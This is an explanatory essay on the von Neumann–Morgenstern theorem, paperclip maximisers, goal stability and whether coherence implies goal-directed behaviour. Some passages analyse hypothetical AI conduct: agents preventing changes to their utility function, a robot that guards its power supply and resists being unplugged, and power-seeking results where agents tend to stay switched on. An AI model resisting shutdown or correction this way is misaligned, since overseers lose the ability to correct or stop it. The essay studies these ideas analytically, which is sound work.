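# Can a stable expected-utility maximiser with a fixed goal be built? What the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework does and does not guarantee

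## What is an expected-utility maximiser, and what does a fixed goal mean?

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences bear on choice, where it serves mainly as a standard for rational decisions under uncertainty. Writers on advanced AI use it as a model of a very capable machine. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose utility depends only on paperclips. Much of the argument about such an agent is about whether it would keep pursuing paperclips as it learned more, became more capable and gained the means to alter its own code.

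### A choice between two factories

Suppose an agent can afford to build one paperclip factory and must choose between two designs. The steel-clip factory uses proven machinery and will certainly make 10 million clips, each of which lasts 10 years before rusting away. The coated-clip factory depends on an untried process. With probability 0.5, the process works and the factory makes 5 million clips that last 50 years each. Otherwise, it makes none.

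Decision theorists call each of these designs a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (The steel factory is a lottery with a single outcome.) A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Utility in this sense is not pleasure, and it is not money either. Contemporary theorists typically treat it as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and the preferences can be for anything at all. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

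EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is an outcome, pᵢ its probability and u the utility function. Which factory the agent builds depends on u. If u counts clip-years (clips multiplied by the years each one lasts), the steel factory is worth 100 million. The coated-clip factory is worth 250 million if the process works and nothing if it fails, so its average is 125 million and the agent builds it. Two other utility functions lead to the opposite choice:

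| Utility function (clips and clip-years in millions) | Steel factory | Coated-clip factory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 10 | 2.5 | Steel |
| Clip-years | 100 | 125 | Coated |
| Square root of clip-years | 10 | 7.9 | Steel |

The utility function in the square-root row ranks outcomes in the same order as clip-years do, with more always better. But each additional clip-year adds less utility than the one before, which makes the gamble less attractive. A utility function therefore has to specify how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order.

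We can measure those distances with lotteries, using a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The best outcome here is 250 million clip-years and the worst is none. We look for the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between a gamble on those two outcomes and a certain 100 million. For the clip-year agent that probability is 0.4, since 0.4 × 250 = 100. For the square-root agent it is about 0.63. The coated-clip factory offers a probability of 0.5, so the clip-year agent prefers the factory to the certain 100 million, while the square-root agent prefers the certain 100 million.

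The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. For example, counting in seconds instead of years multiplies every utility by about 31.5 million and changes no decision. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility in this sense if its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, the VNM axioms.

The agent described so far chooses only once. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each time step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever it observes in return. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is a history. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and the agent's belief is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept.

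Such an agent compares policies. "Build the coated-clip factory" is only the first step of a policy. A fuller policy might be to build the factory and, if the first batch rusts, refit it for plain steel. If the refitted factory would yield 60 million clip-years, failure is worth 60 million instead of zero, and the expected utility rises from 125 million to 0.5 × 250 + 0.5 × 60 = 155 million.

Delay can matter too. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the utility of a whole infinite history is a discounted sum:

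u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Each uₜ is the utility at one step, a number from 0 to 1, and γ is the discount factor, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. Suppose the coated-clip factory would open five years after the steel one and, for simplicity, that each factory's whole yield counts at the moment it opens. With one step per year, the 155 million shrinks to 155γ⁵ million. If γ is 0.99, that is about 147 million, and the agent still builds the coated-clip factory. If γ is 0.9, it is about 92 million, and the agent builds the steel factory instead. The agent's choice changes at a γ of roughly 0.916.

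### The paperclip maximiser

The most careful short definition is on the *Paperclip maximizer* wiki page of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. It makes the agent's utility linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This is the clip-year agent with a smaller unit. "Linear" means that twice as many clip-seconds are worth twice as much, so the agent would take any gamble that raised the average number of clip-seconds, however risky. The definition has no discount factor, so a clip-second a billion years from now counts as much as one today.

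The wiki's paperclip maximiser doesn't discount future utility, unlike the agents in Everitt and colleagues' model. In that model, each step adds at most 1 to the discounted sum, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A total measured in clip-seconds has no built-in limit, so a theorem about discounted, bounded utility doesn't automatically apply to the paperclip maximiser.

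The definition also doesn't require the agent to find the best possible action. According to LessWrong, it is enough that the agent, after evaluating the consequences of two actions, always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

Small differences in how the goal is worded can change which actions serve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an agent whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. If that goal is taken literally, the agent could do well by melting its clips down and remaking them, whereas an agent that counts clip-seconds would do much worse by doing this.

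That phrase appears in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), and many later writers credit Bostrom with the thought experiment, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, instead credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list.

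Bostrom and Yudkowsky also meant different things by the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine pursues the goal they wrote, turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. According to the Alignment Forum page, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different failure, in which people give the AI some quite different goal and its internal processes settle on one that nobody specified and that looks arbitrary to any human. This is why the newer name refers to molecular squiggles instead of paperclips.

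### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental* gives the example of getting into a car, which most people do to drive somewhere rather than for its own sake. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* says that the terminal goal of an AI with a utility function is to maximise that function, but cautions that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI. Some authors call a terminal goal a "final goal" or "top goal".

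For the factory owner, paperclips are a terminal goal, while steel, electricity and the factory itself are instrumental. Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalise this distinction. They divide the universe into regions and define the agent's total utility as the sum of its utilities for the state of each region. If a region's utility is the same whatever state the region is in, the agent is indifferent to that region and acts there only instrumentally, to gain resources for use elsewhere. A paperclip maximiser might be indifferent to an iron mine in this sense and still dig it out completely.

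Stability concerns terminal goals only. An agent that gives up on coated clips after a rusty first batch, and refits the plant, has dropped an instrumental goal because its terminal goal has not changed. Someone who watched only the factory might easily mistake this for a change in the terminal goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same exception for instrumental goals, saying that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in light of new information.

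### Three senses of a stable goal

When people say that an agent's goal is stable, they may mean that the agent does not choose to rewrite its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues model this choice by giving each action two parts, something the agent does in the world and a selection of the utility function it will use at the next step. The paperclip agent thus picks both a factory and the standard by which it will judge factories next year. Its goal is stable in this sense if it always selects the utility function it already has. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time, so only the agent's own evaluation of the alternatives can keep its goal in place. *The Superintelligent Will* and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) both argue that an agent would normally have reason to leave its goal alone, but their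 arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent evaluates its future.

Stability can also mean that the utility function goes on referring to the same thing. Imagine that the agent's first model of the world is a list of solid objects, some of which carry the label "paperclip", and that its utility function adds up the labelled ones. Later the agent learns better physics, and its new model contains only particles and fields. Not a character of the utility function has changed, but the label it looks for is gone. This is an ontology shift: a change in the basic objects of an agent's world model, which may leave a goal stated in the old terms undefined. To carry on, the agent needs a rule for which arrangements of particles count as paperclips, and more than one rule will fit all the clips it has seen so far. (Is a clip that somebody has bent straight still a clip?)

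Neither of the formal models above can represent this problem. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility function takes sequences of actions and percepts from sets that are fixed at the outset. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define utility over states of the universe, and their list of possible states never changes. A proof that the agent keeps its utility function would not show whether the function still refers to paperclips.

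In a third sense, a goal is stable if it survives events the agent did not intend. A fault may corrupt the memory that stores the utility function, or developers may retrain the system. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer, which changes the rover's future behaviour just as an edit to its code would. Their work also covers agents that keep their utility function but replace their policy, the rule that picks actions. It shows that such an agent can lose its goal in practice if the new policy no longer serves the utility function.

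A capable agent may also copy itself or design a better machine to take over its work. A paperclip maximiser with no wish to change its goal could still give its successor a different one by mistake. Bostrom suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that software agents able to copy themselves and swap memories might be better distinguished by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. On that view, the goal has to last through a whole line of systems, and an error could enter at each handover.

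A goal can easily be fixed in one of these senses but not in another. An agent might protect its utility function perfectly, yet find that the function loses its meaning when the agent learns new physics. Another agent might preserve both the function and its meaning for a century, then lose them to a hardware fault. In the strict sense, a fixed goal is a terminal goal that keeps both its formula and its meaning as the agent learns, grows more capable or rewrites itself. An agent that just declines to edit its own utility function meets only part of that definition.

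### Possible, buildable, likely

The claim that a paperclip maximiser is impossible can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

One question is whether such an agent is logically possible, meaning that there could, without contradiction, be an agent at any level of capability that maximises expected paperclips and has a fixed goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim of this type. It holds that, in principle and with few exceptions, an agent's intelligence places no limit on which final goal it can have. He adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

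To specify and build a paperclip maximiser, an engineer would need a utility function that picks out paperclips in the real world, and a machine with finite computing power that actually chooses by it. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal like this would be easier to create than one with human-like values. But creating an AI with human-like values is very hard, so a paperclip maximiser could be easier to create and still be difficult.

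Whether AI development would tend to produce an expected-utility maximiser with a fixed goal depends on how developers make their systems and what those methods favour. Such an agent could be possible to build and still never appear. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would keep its top goal, but his argument applies only to a system with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He notes that humans may have no top goal, and he recommends that designers give a superintelligence an explicit one. This recommendation would hardly be necessary if every route to advanced AI produced such a goal.

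## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove?

In the factory example, we measured an agent's utilities by looking at which gambles it would accept. That only works if the agent rates gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent rates gambles this way if and only if its preferences meet the four VNM axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result answered economists' doubts about whether utility could be a number. According to *Preference*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility. If somebody chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn only the order of the three drinks. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

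Ranking outcomes in order doesn't provide enough information to average them. The clip-year and square-root agents, for example, ranked outcomes in the same order but built different factories. Ramsey saw in 1926 that the missing information, how far apart the outcomes are in value, can be inferred from choices between gambles. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern.

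### The four axioms

The VNM axioms concern an agent's preferences over lotteries. We write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B if it is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B if either is true. The prize in a lottery can be another lottery. We write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
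| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | The comparisons form a single ranking with no loops. |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C for some p between 0 and 1 | Some gamble on the better and worse lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. |
| Independence | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 and up to 1 | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. |

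Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither and a small improvement to one does not change that. Suppose an agent that likes both clips and staples has no preference between 100 clips and 100 staples. If it is indifferent, it will prefer 101 clips to 100 staples. If it still has no preference after the extra clip is added, it has a preferential gap.

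For transitivity, *Preference* borrows a character called Maurice from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains, because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Offered the mountains or home, though, he would choose the mountains, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences go round in a circle, and no three numbers can do that. (The circle disappears if staying at home out of cowardice counts as a separate outcome from just staying at home.)

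An agent that wants only paperclips can still violate continuity. It might prefer 1,000 clips to 100 and 100 to none, but refuse any risk of ending up with none. Given a choice between 100 clips for certain and a gamble that yields 1,000 with probability p and none otherwise, it takes the certain 100 for every p below 1, even 0.999999, and switches to the 1,000 at p = 1, so it is never indifferent between the two. No utility function fits this agent, because u(100) would have to exceed p·u(1,000) + (1 − p)·u(0) for every p below 1. That would make u(100) at least as high as u(1,000), but the agent prefers 1,000 clips to 100, so u(100) must be lower.

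Independence rests on the idea that an agent can ignore whatever its choice doesn't affect. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains it with a coin toss. The agent chooses between lotteries A and B, but gets its choice only if the coin lands tails. On heads it gets C either way. Its choice matters only on tails, so it should choose as if tails were certain. The table excludes p = 0 because both mixtures would then be C.

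People who understand probability well still violate independence. *Game Theory*, an open textbook (Bonanno, 2015), describes a 1952 survey by the French economist Maurice Allais of people well trained in probability. Most preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. But most also preferred $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

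To see the conflict, let G be a gamble with an 89-in-90 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Both questions offer a choice between G and $1 million in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, both options pay nothing in the first question and $1 million in the second. By independence, anyone who chooses G in the first question must also choose it in the second. Most of Allais's respondents did not, so no utility function on sums of money can describe their choices. Bonanno concludes that we should read expected-utility theory as an account of how rational people should choose, not of how people do choose.

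### The theorem

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries A and B:

A ≿ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B)

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem, which means it proves that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* calls such a function an "encoding" of the preferences.

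One direction of the theorem is easy to prove: any agent that ranks lotteries by the average of some function, whatever the function, satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They satisfy independence because EU(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C), so when A and B are each mixed with C in the same proportions, the C term is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. They satisfy continuity because, if A is preferred to B and B to C, the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C when p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)).

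Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that u is unique up to positive scaling and shifting. If u represents the agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. *Preference* compares this to temperature. A reading of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a reading of 10, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning apart from the scale. Comparisons between intervals are meaningful because they hold on both scales. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and in Fahrenheit those steps are 18 and 9 degrees.

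In the same way, "this factory has twice the utility of that one" depends on where we put the zero, but "the step from the worst outcome to this one is a tenth of the step from the worst to the best" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we also can't compare two agents' utilities. Each agent's scale has its own zero and unit, and nothing in the theorem links them.

Textbooks differ in their lists of axioms. Bonanno combines completeness and transitivity into one axiom and adds an axiom that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. *Preference* adds the condition that an agent is indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. That condition holds automatically in the version here, which defines a lottery as a list of final outcomes and their probabilities. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents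 a proof in Lean 4, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument. There is no serious dispute about the proof, only about whether agents satisfy the axioms and what it means if they do.

### How the proof works

The harder direction is to construct a utility function for any agent that satisfies the axioms. Bonanno's proof for a finite list of outcomes goes roughly as follows.

Completeness and transitivity imply that the agent can rank the outcomes, so we can pick a best one and a worst one. (If the agent is indifferent between all of them, any constant utility function represents its preferences.) Let R(p) be the reference gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

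The agent must prefer reference gambles with a higher p. For example, we can arrange R(0.5) and R(0.2) so that both give the best outcome in the same 20% of cases and the worst in the same 50%. They differ only in the remaining 30%, where R(0.5) gives the best outcome and R(0.2) gives the worst. Independence means the shared cases don't affect the preference, so the agent must prefer R(0.5).

By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome x and some reference gamble R(p). This p is unique, because the agent is never indifferent between two different reference gambles. We define u(x) to be that p. The best outcome then has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and the rest fall in between.

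Now take any lottery, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. By independence, we can replace x₁ with its reference gamble and the agent will like the new lottery exactly as much as the old one. We do the same for x₂ and so on, until the only possible prizes left are the best outcome and the worst. The overall probability of the best outcome is now:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. The agent is therefore indifferent between any lottery L and the reference gamble R(EU(L)). Since it prefers reference gambles with a higher probability of the best outcome, it prefers lotteries with a higher expected utility.

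Bonanno proves uniqueness by rescaling. Suppose two utility functions both represent the agent's preferences. We can scale and shift each of them so that the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has 1. If they still differ on some outcome, the first might give it 0.3 and the second 0.2. Both give 0.3 to R(0.3), the lottery that yields the best outcome with probability 0.3 and the worst otherwise. R(0.3) is then as good as the outcome under the first function but better under the second, so the two functions can't represent the same preferences.

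### Two agents that want only paperclips

Suppose the possible outcomes are 0, 100 and 1,000 paperclips. Two agents satisfy the axioms and prefer more paperclips to fewer. For each agent, we set u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1, then ask what chance of getting 1,000 paperclips, and otherwise none, the agent would consider as good as getting 100 for certain.

The first agent's answer is 10%, so its u(100) is 0.1. Its utility is linear in the number of clips, since 100 is a tenth of 1,000. The second agent needs a 30% chance, so its u(100) is 0.3 and its utility is not linear. The first 100 clips are worth 0.3 to this agent, and the next 900 together are worth only 0.7.

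With these numbers we can predict how each agent will choose between any two lotteries on the three outcomes. One of the lotteries below gives 100 clips with probability 0.5, 1,000 with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.4. To find its utility for the second agent, we replace the 100 clips with a 30% chance of 1,000, as in the proof. The total chance of 1,000 clips becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

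| Lottery | Average number of clips | Utility for the 10% agent | Utility for the 30% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50% chance of 100, 10% chance of 1,000 | 150 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 20% chance of 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two agents rank these lotteries in opposite orders, though both care only about paperclips. They disagree only about how much risk to take, but if we saw them choose differently, we might assume that they had different goals.

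The theorem gives no reason to prefer either of them. Bonanno stresses that rationality can't require a particular attitude to risk, which only reflects the agent's preferences. LessWrong's definition of a paperclip maximiser, with utility linear in clip-seconds, therefore goes beyond the axioms by fixing an attitude to risk as well as a goal.

Even for the first agent, we have established that utility is linear only on these three outcomes. We can extend the scale upwards with a method from *Preference*, by asking what chance of 10,000 clips (and otherwise none) would be as good as 1,000 for certain. If the answer is again 10%, then u(10,000) = 1/0.1 = 10 and the utility is still linear. If the answer is 50%, u(10,000) is only 2. Bonanno calculates that m outcomes take at most m − 1 questions, one for the ranking and the rest for probabilities. Measuring an agent's utility for every whole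 number of clips from 0 to 1,000 could therefore take 1,000 questions.

No finite number of questions would be enough if the number of clips were unlimited. The theorem still holds for infinitely many outcomes, as long as each lottery has finitely many possible prizes. Lotteries with infinitely many prizes can cause problems when utility has no upper limit.

### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem takes a list of outcomes as given. Someone has to draw up that list and decide, for instance, whether 100 steel clips and 100 coated clips are one outcome or two. This decision matters a great deal, as Maurice's case suggests.

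The theorem also takes probabilities as given. *Projective Expected Utility* (2008) describes this setting as appropriate when the uncertainty is purely objective, as with dice or a roulette wheel, where the frequencies are known. The coated-clip factory had no known frequencies, and its 0.5 chance of success was simply assumed. If the agent has to form its own estimate, the theorem doesn't determine what that estimate should be, or even show that the agent's uncertainty must take the form of probabilities.

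Leonard Savage filled this gap in 1954 with a different representation theorem. In his framework an agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, with no probabilities attached. Savage proved that if preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to positive scaling and shifting, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. But his axioms are more demanding than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. One requires the agent to be able to divide the possible states into events as improbable as we like. *Preference* says that nobody can seriously regard some of Savage's conditions as requirements of rationality.

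Savage's method cannot find probabilities in every set of preferences, as an example that Bonanno takes from Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on blue, which suggests that they think fewer than 30 balls are blue. But many of the same people rate a bet on "blue or yellow" at least as highly as a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think at least 30 are blue. No estimate of the number of blue balls fits both preferences.

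The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything. Bonanno calls a utility function a tool for representing somebody's ranking, "nothing more than that". He adds that it would make no sense to ask people what their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is, and that before 1944 nobody could even have thought of the question. A factory controller might work from a stored table that lists which lottery to pick from any pair. If the table satisfies the axioms, some utility function describes its choices, even though the machine contains no number for the value of a clip.

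*Preference* sets out the further premises needed to conclude that a rational agent should rank lotteries by their expected utility. One is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. Another is that the function we construct from those preferences is the agent's true utility function, which measures how much it wants each outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove either premise. They remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which it is legitimate to take averages.

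The theorem does not explain where preferences come from. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern also left open what our preferences should be in any given setting. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible can both satisfy every axiom, and neither is more rational than the other by this standard.

### Paperclips on Monday, staples on Tuesday

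The theorem concerns the preferences an agent has at a single time. They cover every lottery, including many that nobody will ever offer the agent, so they can't be a record of past choices. *Preference* points out that even a hypothetical offer can be misleading, because an agent that receives an offer learns something from it. Suppose a woman wants peace in Syria and to be able to play the piano. If somebody offers her a lottery between the two, she can work out that one of them is about to come true. Her choice would then reflect her beliefs after the offer, which may differ from those she had before.

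An agent might want only paperclips on Monday and only staples on Tuesday. It would then rank lotteries by the average number of paperclips on Monday and by the average number of staples on Tuesday. Any agent that ranks lotteries by an average satisfies all four axioms, so this one satisfies them on each day and is, on each day, an expected-utility maximiser in the theorem's full sense.

Suppose the agent starts with 100 clips and 100 staples and considers only the stock it will hold at the end of each day. On Monday it trades all its staples for one clip, which leaves it with 101 clips. On Tuesday it trades all 101 clips for one staple. Each trade raised its utility on the day it made the trade, but it now has fewer clips and fewer staples than it started with.

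None of the axioms rules this out, because none of them relates Monday's preferences to Tuesday's. The agent satisfies the axioms on each day, with a different utility function each time. It would appear to break them if we ignored the dates and pooled the choices from both days, because it would then seem to prefer clips to staples and also staples to clips. We also can't use the theorem to combine the two functions by adding them. Their units are as arbitrary as those of two separate agents, so the theorem gives no rate at which to exchange Monday's utility for Tuesday's.

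An agent with one unchanging goal covering both days would act differently. If it wanted to maximise clips held on Monday evening plus staples held on Tuesday evening, it would refuse the first trade, because it would gain one clip but lose 100 staples that it will want the next day.

For the agent's utility function to stay the same, a further condition must hold, that Tuesday's utility function equals a·u + b, where u is Monday's and a is positive. A fixed goal requires at least this, and also that "paperclip" keep the same meaning. If on Monday the agent cared about how many clips there would be on Wednesday, and foresaw a change in its utility function, it would have a reason to prevent the change. That reason would come from what it wanted and foresaw, not from the axioms, since an agent that cared only about Monday's clips would satisfy them just as well and have no such reason.

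## Does behaving like a utility maximiser amount to having a goal?

An agent that satisfies the VNM axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This does not show that the agent has a goal, as a paperclip maximiser does, because we can find a utility function to fit any behaviour, including behaviour with no aim.

### A utility function for every policy

Everitt and colleagues give the recipe in their work on self-modification. Take any policy π. At each step, the utility is 1 if the agent's latest action is the one π prescribes for the history so far, and 0 if it is any other action:

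u(history, action) = 1 if action = π(history), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step and so reaches the highest possible discounted total, which is 100 if γ is 0.99. An agent that disobeys π only on the third step gets 100 − 0.99², or about 99.02. So π is optimal for this utility function, whatever π is. The agent's beliefs about the world make no difference, because the utility depends only on whether the agent does what π prescribes.

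Histories in this model never end. If the agent can break down or lose power, the recipe needs a small change. Suppose π walks a robot into a pit on the third step, after which the robot takes no more actions and earns no more utility. Ignoring discounting, the robot earns 3 by following π. If it stops short of the pit, it earns nothing on the third step, but it can then obey π for another 100 steps and earn 102 in all. To make π optimal again, we set the utility to 0 at every step from the first disobedience onwards. Stopping short of the pit then earns 2, which is less than the 3 from following π.

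### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a construction like this to argue that maximising a utility function is not the same as having a goal. His example, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates, is a robot that just twitches. We can picture it as a random number generator driving a set of motors. The robot perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever actually results from its twitches and 0 to everything else.

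This robot is very different from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. The second robot would have reason to guard its power supply and stop people from unplugging it, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous. The first robot does nothing to protect itself. If its motors burn out, we say that the history with the highest utility was one in which they burned out at that moment. No outcome can contradict the fitted utility function, because we write it after the fact.

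Behaviour that seems to break the axioms can also be described as maximising expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but its utilities may depend on when it has each fruit. It could prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. An apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 are then different options, so there is no circle. Bales concludes that if all we know about a future AI is that it will act as if it were maximising expected utility, we know nothing about how it will behave.

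In an online exchange, *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, one participant asks what observation could ever count against the VNM formalism, rather than just show that a particular agent violates the axioms. Another answers that the theory has sometimes predicted the economy as no other theory could. The formalism could be untestable on its own and still contribute to such predictions, because economists usually add assumptions about what people want, such as that more money is better than less. The theorem doesn't supply those assumptions.

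### Histories and states of the world

The fitted utility function works because it can give every history its own number. An agent with two actions and two possible percepts has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories after ten steps. Because the axioms don't link the utility of one history to that of another, and no history repeats, we could watch the agent for years without learning what it would do next.

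We can make predictions if utility depends on something that different histories can share, such as the state of the world they lead to. Suppose a machine starts with two paperclips and acts twice. Each time, it can make a paperclip, scrap one or do nothing, which gives nine sequences. The table shows what we can predict from three assumptions about its utility function.

| Utility depends on | Prediction |
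|---|---|
| The whole sequence of actions | None. Any of the nine sequences could be the best. |
| The final number of clips, in any way | Sequences that end with the same number are equally good. |
| The final number of clips, and more is better | The machine presses twice. |

The assumption in the middle row is weak enough to allow behaviour other than making clips. A machine whose utility is highest at exactly two clips could spend both turns doing nothing, and one whose utility is highest at zero would scrap both. The preference for more clips makes the behaviour recognisable as clip-making.

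The middle row also depends on what we include in the state. If the machine keeps a log of its actions and we count the log as part of the world, all nine sequences lead to different states and the top row applies. Real computers keep logs, so a utility function over world states has predictive content only if it leaves out most of the world.

Even then, we need to know what the agent believes. Bales points out that we can choose the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation as freely as the utilities. A machine that does nothing might be a clip maximiser that believes the press is about to explode and destroy its stock. To rule this out, we have to assume that its beliefs roughly follow the evidence.

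Whether utility is assigned to histories or to states also matters for formal work on whether agents seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* considers reward functions that score the states an agent passes through, and proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most of these functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. Many environments where the agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

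Suppose, for example, that an agent first chooses whether to stay on or be off, and then has three more steps with two actions at each. If it stays on, it can reach eight different final states. If it is off, it can reach only one. If we give each of the nine states a random utility, there is an eight-in-nine chance that the best state requires staying on. Now suppose we give random utilities to histories of actions instead. If the model lets the switched-off agent keep selecting actions that have no effect, eight histories follow from each choice. The best history is then equally likely to begin with either choice, so the agent no longer tends to stay on.

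### Shah's conclusion

"Coherence" here means having preferences that meet conditions such as the VNM axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out Shah's argument that coherence doesn't entail goal-directed behaviour, because coherence excludes no behaviour and some behaviour is not directed at a goal. The argument needs no exact definition of "goal-directed", as long as the definition excludes some behaviour.

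An intelligent robot could twitch like this too. It could have an excellent model of the world, and even be able to work out how to bring about any outcome, while its motors went on following the random numbers. Shah accepts that nobody would bother to build such a robot, but he argues that this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorem.

If an AI could predict the result of every action perfectly, it would never have to choose between lotteries with more than one possible outcome, so the continuity and independence axioms would not constrain its choices. The remaining axioms would require only that it rank outcomes without loops. A paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous in that world as in ours, so the danger must come from which outcomes it ranks highest, and the theorem does not restrict that ranking.

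Shah's conclusion doesn't apply in the same way to a machine that calculates with an explicit utility function. Somebody or something has to write that function down, which limits how complicated it can be. A function that counts clips fits into a few lines of code once the machine can recognise a clip, whereas a function fitted to a million random twitches needs a record of all of them. Shah expects that a machine maximising an explicit utility function would usually behave as though it had a goal. The paperclip maximiser of the thought experiment is normally this kind of machine.

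### Simple goals about the world

Many people who think of advanced AI as an expected-utility maximiser accept all this but say it misses their point. They claim that a capable agent will act as if it had a fairly simple utility function over states of the world, not just that some function can be fitted to its behaviour.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* defends a version of this claim that depends on what is useful to an observer. If it is a good idea for you to model an agent as an expected-utility maximiser, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. The model doesn't help with the twitching robot, because we have to know the twitches before we can write the utility function. It helps a lot with a strong chess program. We may be unable to guess the program's next move, but if we know that it is trying to win and is much better than its opponent,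 we can be fairly sure that it will win.

I think this is a good account of when the word "maximiser" is useful. But it starts with an agent that we already find worth modelling as a maximiser, so we can't use it to determine whether future AI systems will be like that.

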